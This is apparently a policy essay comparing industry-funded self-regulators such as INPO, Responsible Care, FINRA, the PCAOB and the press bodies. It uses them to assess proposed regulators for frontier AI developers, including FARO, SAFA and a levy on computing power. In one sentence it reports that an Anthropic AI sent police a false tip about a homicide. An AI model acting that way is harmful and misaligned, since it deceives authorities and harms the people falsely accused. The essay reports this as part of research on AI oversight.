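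In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) argues that the arrangement still works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might hurt. Someone choosing an electric heater doesn't want it to catch fire, so shoppers prefer heaters with a mark they trust. The manufacturer therefore wants tests strict enough to preserve that trust.

UL's history supports the argument only modestly, because Weil gives no figures on whether UL's tests became easier after manufacturers began to pay. UL had also built its reputation while insurers were paying, so manufacturers were buying a mark that people already trusted. A new laboratory with no reputation to lose might have behaved differently.

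The Gujarat results fit the argument. The people who lived with the pollution did not choose the auditors and were mostly not the plants' customers, so customers gave the plants little reason to want an honest audit. A separate study by the same economists still found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. Apparently some plants valued an honest report, but too few to make audits reliable overall.

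In the factory audits, the brands risked bad publicity, while the physical danger fell on the workers. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found in a second paper that working conditions improved more at factories whose buyers were more sensitive to exposure. Public embarrassment can partly replace physical danger as a reason for brands to care about working conditions, but a brand can also avoid embarrassment if nobody finds the violations.

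Credit ratings show that risk to the buyer is not enough to keep inspectors honest. Investors lose money when an agency is too generous, just as a shopper suffers when a heater catches fire, yet S&P's ratings rose most for the bonds with the largest conflicts of interest. Enron's shareholders were at risk too, but Arthur Andersen, the auditor their company chose, did not protect them.

The buyer must also be able to tell when an inspector has been lenient. An investigator can often trace a house fire to a particular heater, and a few such cases would damage trust in the inspector's mark. An investor may wait years to see a borrower default, and even then may not know whether the rating was too high or the borrower was unlucky. Some buyers do not want a strict inspector, as Egan-Jones's customers seem to have shown. And the buyer is not always the user, as when a landlord chooses a tenant's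 heater.

Insurers can help when a product endangers people other than its buyer. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. Pedestrians have no say in which car a driver buys, but nearly every state requires drivers to carry liability insurance, so insurers pay when a car injures someone. An inaccurate rating could therefore cost the institute's funders money. As Weil acknowledges, this incentive fails for a catastrophe too expensive for the insurer to cover. An insurer with $1 billion in assets loses no more from a $100 billion disaster than from a $1 billion one.

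## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Insurers also put pressure on members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a self-regulator that American nuclear companies founded in 1979. The table compares INPO with eight bodies from other industries.

| Body | Who pays | Must they pay? | Who sets the budget | The board | Backstop | Conflict with a large payer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
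| Press Complaints Commission | A few large publishers and many small ones | No | Publishers' funding body | Funding body influenced the choice of chair | Threat of a statute | Northern & Shell stopped paying and left |
| IPSO | The same mix | Only under five-year contracts | Negotiated with publishers' funding company | Chosen by an appointments panel | Section 40, never in force and repealed in 2024 | Rules against large members but has never fined one |
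| ASA | Anonymous advertisers, plus known platforms | No | Depends on what two collectors pass on | Two-thirds of the Council independent | Trading Standards, Ofcom | None known |
| Public Oversight Board | About 1,200 audit firms, five of them dominant | No | The board, under a cap from 2001 | Chose its own members | SEC | Firms withheld money for a review of themselves |
| PCAOB | Thousands of listed companies | Yes | PCAOB, with SEC approval | SEC appoints | SEC | The audit firms it inspects pay almost nothing |
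| FASB | About 8,700 listed companies | Yes, since the 2002 act | Parent foundation; SEC reviews the fee | Parent foundation appoints | SEC | Made companies expense stock options |
| IASB | Governments, companies, accounting firms | No | Parent foundation | Parent foundation appoints | Authorities that adopt its rules | Gave way to the EU in 2008, before the European Commission became a large payer |
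| FINRA | About 3,200 brokers | Yes | Its own board | Half public members | SEC | Robinhood had to pay about $70 million |
| INPO | 22 nuclear companies | No, but leaving endangers their insurance | Board of company chiefs | Company chiefs | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Helped bring down a member's managers |

Large payers withheld money from two of the six voluntary bodies, the Press Complaints Commission and the Public Oversight Board. Both have since closed, but more because of the phone-hacking and Enron scandals than the missing money. INPO, which is also voluntary, has lasted more than 45 years.

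### The nuclear operators' institute

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 convinced nuclear companies that one bad operator could ruin them all. Every company licensed to run or build a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) ever since. Dues provide most of INPO's budget of about $110 million, or roughly $5 million per member, according to the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). The report comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors, but INPO wrote the chapter about itself.

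On paper, INPO looks captured by the companies it inspects. Their heads hold every board seat except the one held by INPO's own chief executive, and they approve the dues. Outsiders sit only on an advisory council.

INPO's inspections are still demanding. Teams that include engineers on loan from other companies visit each plant about every two years and grade it from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president reads out the grades to the company chiefs at a private meeting, and anyone responsible for a 4 has to explain it on the spot. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill described this meeting in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), when it considered whether oil companies could copy INPO.

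The grades also affect what members pay for insurance. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers plant damage and interruptions to output, and charges less for plants with top grades. A company that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had arranged equivalent oversight. None had ever tried, and the commission thought the insurer's board would quickly discuss ending the cover of any company that did.

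INPO's best-known clash with a company that funds it began in December 1984, when its inspectors reported serious safety problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees slept on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and more sharply worded letters, and the NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut. INPO convened a panel that condemned the company's proposed recovery plan. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

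A typical American reactor produced about 63% of its maximum output in the 1980s and 91% by 2010, while automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year to none (World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*). INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC was inspecting the same plants. INPO keeps its plant reports confidential, so the public cannot check its grades. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants too gently and asked whether industry money compromises it.

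### Responsible Care

American chemical companies faced a similar loss of trust after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Their trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but no pollution targets. Companies assessed their own progress, and nobody had to verify it. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and in the programme's first decade the association expelled no one for falling short.

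*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme reduced pollution, using reports that factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. The data covered 3,606 chemical plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The study weighted releases by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each plant's releases with the amount predicted from its size and line of business.

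About 130 of the companies took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 by 1996. Members tended to be larger and better known than non-members, and dirtier than others in the same line of business. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members. In the simpler comparisons they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies. The cautious conclusion is that the program did not speed up its members' progress on toxic releases. It may have helped in areas the study did not measure, such as worker accidents.

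King and Lenox suggest that membership helped conceal poor performance. A company with a poor record could point to the code after an accident, and outsiders found it harder to tell that company from a careful one.

*Changing Business as Usual* cites a more favourable analysis, which credits the programme with some success and attributes that success to the pressure that executives of leading firms put on laggards. The programme also changed, and King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that a federal report had credited the study with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise.

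### How a threat makes a self-regulator stricter

King and Lenox thought INPO may have done better because the NRC could punish its members. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) uses an economic model to explain why such a threat might work.

Suppose a broker invests a customer's money and it does well. The customer cannot see the true result, so the broker can report a poor one and keep the difference. To prevent this, the customer can promise a success fee large enough that the broker earns more by reporting truthfully, or someone can check reports of poor results and fine brokers who lied. The more likely a check is, the smaller the fee has to be. A self-regulator that wants its members to prosper will therefore check too rarely, which forces customers to pay high fees.

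Suppose the government can also check brokers, but at greater expense. When it does, customers bear the cost and some take their money elsewhere, so brokers lose business. The self-regulator therefore does better by checking just enough to leave the government no reason to step in.

In *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, Van Koten and Ortmann (2014) turned the model into a laboratory game. In the basic version, the self-regulator and the government could each check none, 32% or 67% of poor results. The self-regulator moved first and earned points for its members' gains, while the government earned points for the customers' gains.

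| Self-regulator checks | Members' points if the government never checks | Government's best reply | Members' points after that reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Check 67% | 8 |
| 32% | 17 | Check another 32% | 10 |
| 67% | 11 | Check none | 11 |

With no threat of government action, the self-regulator would check 32% of cases and earn 17 points. When the government might step in, the self-regulator's best choice is to check 67%, and the government then does nothing. People who played the game behaved much as the model predicts.

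The threat works only if the government can see what the self-regulator does. A self-regulator that promised to check 67% but secretly checked 32% would raise its members' points from 11 to 17 if the government believed it. Van Koten (2018), in *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation*, showed that a government in this position cannot trust the announcement and ends up doing all the checking itself. He suggested light supervision, limited to verifying that the self-regulator carries out its announced policy.

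The model leaves out dues and resignations. It assumes that the self-regulator is loyal to its members, which is disputed for most real bodies. But it shows that even a loyal self-regulator can be strict if the alternative is worse for its members.

### Few voluntary payers make a body timid

The press bodies offer some support for this first hypothesis. The Press Complaints Commission preferred mediation to rulings, and IPSO has never opened a standards investigation. The Public Oversight Board was weak rather than timid. It agreed to investigate the largest audit firms, but the firms stopped it. Braver staff could not have solved this problem, because the board's weakness came from its dependence on a few payers.

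INPO is the clearest counterexample, since it confronted Philadelphia Electric even though it had few members and a board of company chiefs. IPSO also upholds complaints against its largest members, and the IASB required companies to expense stock options while it relied on donations.

How much a payer would lose by leaving seems to explain more than the number of payers does. Northern & Shell's newspapers carried on as before after it left the press commission. A nuclear company that left INPO would save perhaps $5 million a year but put its insurance at risk. The hypothesis is more convincing if it covers only payers who would lose little by leaving.

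### Arm's-length collection protects only where payers are many

The ASA's anonymous levy fits this hypothesis. IPSO has far fewer payers, and everyone would notice if a national newspaper group stopped paying. The ASA lost some of its protection when Google and Meta began making contributions it could identify.

However, the main difference between the two British systems may be how much power the funding company has, rather than how many firms pay it. Publishers run IPSO's funding company, which also approves the Editors' Code. That much power would be a problem even if a thousand publishers paid the company.

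A collector is also not always necessary. The PCAOB bills companies itself without obvious harm, since they must pay regardless of what it does. The hypothesis is plausible for voluntary levies, but the evidence for it is little more than a comparison of newspaper and advertising regulation in Britain.

### Compulsory fees move the pressure to politicians and supervisors

The House voted to abolish the PCAOB in 2025, and the SEC later cut its budget. FINRA's disciplinary cases also fell as the administration took a lighter approach to regulation. Peirce argues in *The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* that FINRA is not accountable to the industry, as a true self-regulator would be, or to the public in the way a government agency must be.

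Politicians also put pressure on bodies funded by donations, as they did when companies lobbied against FASB's stock-option rule in the 1990s and the IASB's fair-value rule in 2008. A compulsory fee therefore mainly removes another source of pressure, the threat to withhold donations, rather than creating political pressure.

Some of the industry's influence may stay within the regulator even when membership is mandatory. Dealers had to belong to FINRA's predecessor, and they still captured it. Political pressure can also take a long time to arrive. The PCAOB had existed for more than 20 years before the recent cuts.

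### Budget limits restrict investigations more than verdicts

Ruling on a single complaint is cheap, but inspecting a nuclear plant has traditionally required 18 to 25 experts, and INPO borrows about 650 people a year for short assignments on top of its staff of roughly 375 (NRC). A body with IPSO's £3 million could not afford anything similar.

The audit firms seem to have understood the difference. In 2000 they refused to pay for particular reviews by the Public Oversight Board but did not withhold money for its other work. In Gujarat, some underpaid pollution auditors probably skipped the measurements but still submitted reports.

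Other evidence suggests that money is often not the main constraint. IPSO's rules discourage investigations, and press councils with public money rarely started them either. FINRA brought fewer cases in a year when it had enough money to give rebates. Contrary to the hypothesis, the ASA shifted much of its modest budget from complaints to monitoring.

The hypothesis is probably right about bodies with very little money. Once a body can afford inspectors, its powers and its leaders' priorities seem to matter more than how much money it has.

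### A credible backstop matters more than the source of the money

INPO and Responsible Care are the best pair for testing this. Company executives controlled both, but INPO's members faced an agency that could close their plants, and chemical companies faced no comparable check on whether they followed Responsible Care's code. Britain's voluntary audit levy kept coming in while ministers had the power to make it compulsory. Australian publishers accepted a four-year notice period while they feared legislation.

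The coal ash case shows what can happen when self-regulation has no government regulation behind it. American electricity companies adopted a voluntary plan for managing this toxic waste, and the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back from regulating it. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the waste (*Changing Business as Usual*).

But oversight by a powerful agency is not enough to make self-regulation work. The SEC oversaw the Public Oversight Board before Enron and the NASD while dealers kept spreads wide. In 2004 it also let investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended the programme four years later, calling it "fundamentally flawed". In each case the SEC had plenty of authority but either learned too little or acted too late.

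Who pays still matters a great deal when the inspected party also chooses the inspector. In Gujarat, auditors routinely filed false reports even though the pollution regulator could withdraw their certificates. The British case is a different problem for the hypothesis, because publishers renewed IPSO's funding just after Parliament had removed the threat of section 40.

On balance, the evidence suggests that the backstop matters more than the source of the money for bodies that members run together, such as INPO. When a client hires its own inspector, the evidence that payment and selection matter is stronger than any evidence on backstops.

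### What so few cases can predict

These nine bodies cannot be used to settle the five hypotheses, because they differ in their powers, their countries and the kind of misconduct they look for, and several explanations fit almost every row of the table. They are also not a random sample. Many became well documented because something had gone wrong, and quiet successes may have left fewer records. Nash observes in a National Academies chapter that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries the public already saw as untrustworthy or unsafe.

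The timing of reforms is a worse problem, because any improvement in conduct that followed may have had little to do with the new funding. Congress gave the PCAOB a statutory fee, legal powers and its own inspectors all at once, just after the Enron scandal had alarmed auditors. INPO began when nuclear companies were unusually afraid of another accident and the government was tightening its own rules.

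King and Lenox found that members of Responsible Care did no better than chemical companies that stayed out. A comparison of before and after would have made the programme look successful, because the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half between 1987 and 1996, and the decline sped up after the programme began. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because many companies had not joined. Nobody can make that comparison for INPO, since every American operator joined.

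Success in one industry may also depend on conditions that others lack. *Changing Business as Usual* recommended a safety institute for offshore oil but warned against copying INPO wholesale. Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few known designs, whereas oil companies keep moving to new sites and guard their technology from competitors. The commission also thought the oil industry's main lobby group was unfit to run the institute, while INPO does not lobby for nuclear power.

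The cases are more useful for predicting how payers will apply pressure than how often a regulator will fail. The audit firms' refusal to pay in 2000 shows how a few large payers can stop an investigation. Another body with the same weakness should expect the same tactic, but the case doesn't show how likely payers are to use it. Only the Gujarat experiment assigned a payment system at random, and it changed several other things at the same time.

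## Plans for an industry-funded regulator of frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a self-regulator for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. They had first wanted a private body under federal supervision, and that plan got as far as a draft executive order. Unless the three founders bind themselves by contract, any of them could leave the self-regulator and keep selling AI. Northern & Shell left the Press Complaints Commission in this way and continued to sell newspapers.

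### From Google's paper to a stalled order

In June 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published ideas for federal regulation. OpenAI wanted Congress to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government institute that tests advanced models, and to override state AI laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic preferred a federal agency. Google preferred a private regulator, which its paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) named the Frontier AI Regulatory Organization (FARO).

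The FARO would set standards for building, testing and releasing frontier models, and the industry would pay for it. A government department, perhaps Commerce, Treasury or Energy, would supervise the FARO. Any company that developed a frontier model would become a member. For now, that could mean any model trained with at least 10^26 calculations. Independent directors and industry representatives would share the board. The paper contains no fee formula and does not specify who would choose the directors.

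Google listed the PCAOB, which oversees auditors, among its precedents and described them all as industry-funded bodies with binding rules for their members. That description is misleading for the PCAOB, because the audit firms it inspects pay almost nothing toward its budget. A FARO funded by its members would be more like FINRA, which regulates brokers.

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a similar plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It called for a standards body under federal oversight, with independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers on its board. Industry would probably provide most of the money, because the body would need highly paid staff and a lot of computing power. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work,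 a model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States.

Three days later, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, for a regulator modeled on FINRA. The new regulator would report to the SEC, which already supervises FINRA. The SEC knows how to oversee a self-regulator but has no staff who can judge whether an AI model would help someone build a biological weapon.

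AI developers and the government both had reasons to want a formal system that summer. The Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic disable a new model, Fable 5, and the White House had then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, concluded that neither side thought this improvised approach was working. Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who once worked in the White House budget office, had proposed a supervised self-regulator for AI in April.

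The executive order then stalled. The draft did not win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Writing for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the stall more specifically to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both accounts rely on the same report in The Information, a technology news outlet, and both may be right. Zuckerberg also reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

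The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government went any further, 李 adds. The three companies had asked for supervision, whereas broker and audit regulation began with a government threat to industries that preferred to regulate themselves.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had been discussing such a body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for developers to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes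 Shape* reported that the companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. Its working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

SAFA would have four main jobs, by 李's account:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- working out how developers should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made
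- certifying auditors

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. CAISI already does some testing, but some members of the group doubted it had the resources to keep up.

The group had discussed several well-known people for chair and chief executive, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; and Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI. Beth Barnes, who founded the model-testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, were possible scientific advisers. Some of the people discussed had not yet been approached. A famous chair could deter founders from interfering by making it embarrassing, but could not force them to fund the regulator.

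The three companies do not appear to have launched SAFA by early December 2026, or to have published a budget, a fee schedule or a list of directors. SAFA's enforcement powers are unknown. Everything public about its design comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information in September, and the plan may have changed since.

A voluntary accord has moved faster than plans for a regulator. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX and the president of OpenAI signed it with Trump on 29 September. Each company promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026),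 in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) points out that the accord also doesn't include a definition of independence or rules for handling conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells such audits and would gain from stricter qualifications for auditors, but the accord does lack both. SAFA could fill the gap by certifying auditors, but three audited companies would then be deciding who is fit to audit them.

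The accord covers Meta and Nvidia, whose chiefs opposed the earlier plan. They may have found the accord easier to accept because it creates no regulator. Each company hires its own auditor and reports to its own board, so there is no common body to fund.

### The forum that already exists

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Its members fund it through fees and their representatives run it, so it is a trade body for safety research and information sharing. Google's paper proposes that the FARO borrow from the Forum's guidelines.

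The forum does not judge its members, so they have little reason to resent it. It could therefore be a good place to agree on how to test a model but unfit to rule that a member had failed the test. SAFA's planners seem to have understood this, since they are setting up a new organisation with a stronger role in testing instead of expanding the forum.

### The designs side by side

The first four of the questions asked of every body so far give very incomplete answers for the AI plans.

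| Design | Who pays | Must they pay? | Who sets the budget | Who chooses the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's FARO | Industry | Apparently, once they build a frontier model | Not stated | Not stated |
| Hassabis's standards body | Mostly industry | Not stated; model reviews voluntary at first | Not stated | Not stated |
| Treasury-backed plan | Presumably industry, as at FINRA | Not known | Not known | Not known |
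| SAFA | Not known | No law requires it | Not known | Founders' working group is considering leaders |
| Frontier Model Forum | Members, through fees | Only while they remain members | Members' representatives | Members |
| Federal agency | Taxpayers, unless Congress adds fees | Yes | Congress | Normally the president and Senate |
| Thomas's regulator | Computing providers | Yes | The regulator, with its supervisor's approval | Industry and independent governors jointly, for independent seats |
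| Standards without industry money | Neutral funders for standards, industry for shared tools | Multi-year agreements | Not stated | Not stated |

None of these bodies has acted against a large payer. All but the forum are only proposals, and the forum has no power to act against anyone.

Most of the blanks are in the columns about budgets and boards, through which the press and audit industries kept influence over their regulators. Some blanks are to be expected, since Google and Hassabis were writing policy proposals rather than statutes. The last two rows come from outsiders who gave more thought to funding.

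### A charge on computing power

Thomas would charge companies that sell computing power, such as Amazon and Microsoft, rather than AI developers. The companies would pay a charge on the computing power they sell and pass the cost on to their customers. Everyone who uses a large American data centre would then contribute a little, including foreign developers and companies running free models that someone else built. No developer could threaten to stop paying, because the charge would be part of its computing bill. The regulator would set its own budget, its government supervisor would approve it, and Congress would fix a minimum and a maximum rate.

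Thomas gives no rate, so this example tries two from advertising levies, the 0.05% that Australian advertisers pay and the 0.1% that British advertisers pay. Computing spending is hard to measure, so the example uses investment by four large American technology companies as a rough stand-in. Suppose that in 2026 Amazon invests $220 billion, Alphabet (Google's parent) $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $145 billion, a total of $740 billion.

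| | Levy of 0.05% | Levy of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Total yield | $370 million | $740 million |
| Amazon's payment | $110 million | $220 million |
| Alphabet's payment | $102.5 million | $205 million |
| Microsoft's payment | $85 million | $170 million |
| Meta's payment | $72.5 million | $145 million |
| Equal dues from three founders for the same total | $123 million each | $247 million each |
| Dues from the other two if one founder leaves | $185 million each | $370 million each |

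The lower rate would raise slightly more than the PCAOB's 2026 budget of $362 million and more than three times the budget of INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulator.

It is hard to imagine voluntary dues raising $370 million a year. INPO's members pay about $5 million each on average, and at that rate three founders would raise $15 million a year, the same as a levy of about 0.002%. Thomas suggests $1 million as a benchmark for an AI engineer's annual pay, so $15 million would hire 15 engineers and leave nothing for computers, lawyers or rent. With $370 million, the regulator could spend half on computing and other costs and still hire 185 engineers.

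The charge would add little to customers' bills, even if providers passed on the whole 0.05%. A developer that rented $10 billion of computing would pay $5 million, a start-up that rented $20 million would pay $10,000, and a university laboratory that rented $100,000 would pay $50.

Investment is a crude stand-in because it includes land and buildings, Amazon's warehouses, and data centres abroad. The example also leaves out other providers, such as Oracle. Investment can fall much faster than use of the data centres already built. If the four companies cut their investment by a third, a levy of 0.05% would yield $247 million instead of $370 million. Thomas's minimum rate would not prevent the drop, because it is also a percentage. Dividing a fixed total among the payers, as the PCAOB does, would avoid this problem.

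The levy also spreads the burden less widely than it seems to. In this example, four companies pay the whole levy, and the largest contributes 30%. One of them, Alphabet, owns a developer that the regulator would oversee. Amazon has invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. If the levy were voluntary, these companies would have as much power as any founder of SAFA, since a company will question a bill for $110 million. Thomas's plan avoids this because the law would require them to pay.

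Passing the law would be difficult, because Congress would have to do it over the objections of some of the richest companies in the world. On these assumptions, a levy of 0.05% would lower Google's bill slightly compared with equal dues, and Meta, whose chief executive reportedly opposed a standards body, would owe $72.5 million.

### No industry money for the standards

Nguyen and colleagues would split the regulator's work into three parts, each funded separately. They published their plan through the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and coauthor Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the government's standards institute.

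Under this proposal, only neutral funders outside the industry would pay for the work of defining "safe" and "tested", and "no dollar generated by an AI company" would influence it. Developers could instead pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that builds common benchmarks. Organisations with a record of public service would carry out the tests, such as the research institute RAND on national security and the Center for Democracy & Technology on civil rights.

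Under this arrangement, a developer unhappy that its model keeps failing a test of whether it helps hackers could stop paying for the software that runs the test. But people it has never paid would still define a failing score, and withdrawing the money would damage tools that every other developer's tests also run on.

The rule is affordable because writing standards costs far less than testing. The International Accounting Standards Board had an income of £28.3 million in 2025, and a few governments or foundations could provide that much for AI. It is harder to find funders who are both neutral and reliable. One donor to press regulation in Britain had a grudge, and some governments use the international accounting standards without helping to fund them.

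Philanthropy poses a particular problem in AI because so much of the new money comes from AI companies. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund. That stake would be worth $100 billion if the company reached a value of $2 trillion, according to *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Read strictly, the rule would exclude grants from that fund and perhaps from Anthropic's early employees.

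The rule may not need to be so strict. Neutral funding would not have helped the accounting board in 2008, when the threat came from politicians. The paper compares industry funding for evaluators to credit ratings, but that comparison fits the White House accord better than a FINRA-style regulator. A developer under the accord can hire another auditor, just as a bond issuer can use another rating agency, but a broker can't switch from FINRA to another regulator.

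The more useful proposal may be to tie funding to access. At present, an evaluator sees a model only if the developer agrees, one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement. Under the proposal, a single contract would cover several years' funding and access to models, including those a company uses only internally, so that the company could not quietly withdraw either. Audit firms withheld documents from the Public Oversight Board, and a secure budget alone would not have given the board access to them.

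### What the older cases predict

Of these plans, SAFA most resembles the self-regulators that their funders have restrained. If its three founders fund it equally, losing one would remove a third of its income, and they don't need membership to get insurance, a licence or anything else they require. SAFA would most likely write sensible general rules and avoid ruling against a founder. Collecting the money through a separate company would not change this, because with only three payers everybody would know who had stopped paying. A small budget would also lead SAFA to favour cheaper jobs, such as incident forms and auditors' certificates, over testing, which needs expensive staff and computers.

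The founders still have something to lose. The public was already worried about AI when they made their plans, and a company that quit a safety body after a bad test result would draw attention from legislatures considering a law. AI developers may share the nuclear companies' fear that one accident could ruin them all, but SAFA would lack the kind of backing INPO gets from the insurer and the federal agency.

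It is hard to judge whether the government would step in if SAFA failed. The stalled order suggests that the White House would not, and VandeHei and Allen wrote in October that Trump had no interest in new regulations. Yet after Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent police a false tip about a homicide, the federal task force overseeing the accord declared that reporting such incidents was "not optional". A government that improvises can still frighten companies, but the game-theory models of self-regulation assume that members can predict how it will respond if they slack off. Developers could not have predicted much about this administration.

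The Frontier Model Forum has just as few funders, and their commitments are just as weak. Because it issues no verdicts, the risk is that its guidelines stay only as strict as its least willing member will accept.

The FARO, Hassabis's body and the Treasury plan would be more secure if Congress made membership compulsory, because developers could no longer threaten to leave. Pressure would then come from the supervising agency and the president instead. Thomas accepts this. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, he writes, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so no choice of supervisor would keep politics out. He proposes a private board whose members only the board itself can remove. That would protect the members' jobs but not the budget, which the supervisor would still approve. The SEC's recent use of its budget power over the PCAOB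 shows how much influence this gives a supervisor.

Hassabis's voluntary first stage could also last longer than intended, whatever the motives of those involved. The promised replacement for Britain's audit regulator had still not been set up seven years after the Kingman review.

The second weakness of Google's plan is its audit process. Developers would hire their own auditors, who would work from a standard set of documents. A developer could fix problems before the auditor finished the report, and only the FARO would see that report. It is reasonable to let a company fix a security hole before anyone writes about it. But even a regulator with compulsory membership and plenty of money would be relying on inspectors chosen by the companies they inspect, an arrangement that produced false reports in Gujarat for years. The FARO could avoid this cheaply by assigning the auditors itself and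 paying them from a common pool.

A federal agency of the kind Anthropic prefers would not depend on industry dues or have industry directors. All the pressure on it would come through Congress and the president, who could deprive it of funding whenever political priorities changed.

Thomas's regulator does best on these tests. Its payers could not leave, it could afford to investigate, and its supervisor could demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and write its own if the regulator's answer was inadequate. This combines the energy regulator's power to order a new standard with the SEC's power to rewrite one. The main doubt is whether Congress would ever create it. As a stopgap, Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, with protection from antitrust law, and that federal agencies buy AI only from companies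 that follow the resulting standards. A developer that left the agreement would risk losing government contracts, which is more than a founder of SAFA would risk by leaving.

The plan from Nguyen and colleagues would protect the standards from payers' influence but leave testing tools partly dependent on payers. Multi-year agreements would delay a withdrawal but not prevent it, as with the press regulator IPSO's five-year contracts. Nguyen and colleagues say little about who could compel a developer to sign.

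### Capture, small rivals and million-dollar engineers

Many critics think that companies should not police themselves at all. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, was also critical, as Stan reported. Nguyen and colleagues expect allied governments to be reluctant to accept standards from an American body that American companies fund. According to 李, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new institution, whether or not it solves the problem. The forum's founders are now planning another body three years later, which lends support to the remark.

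Another worry is that the founders will use the rules against smaller competitors. If a set of safety tests cost $5 million per model, testing one model would take 0.05% of the budget of a developer that spends $10 billion a year, but 5% for one that spends $100 million. The founders would also help decide which models need testing. Meta and most developers of open models would probably not face SAFA's first evaluations, but its standards could cover them once their models were capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that these developers will have had no part in writing the standards.

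Google and Hassabis would exempt anyone below the frontier. Thomas thinks the cost of taking part is trivial compared with the cost of training a frontier model. He would have the government set the threshold rather than the self-regulator, because established companies would set it to suit themselves. This is a good answer for start-ups far below the threshold but a weaker one for a company just above it. He also argues that rivalry will make enforcement stricter, since some developer will always gain from seeing a competitor investigated. That may be true among very large companies, but the regulator that Nasdaq's dealers influenced pursued small-order traders rather than other dealers.

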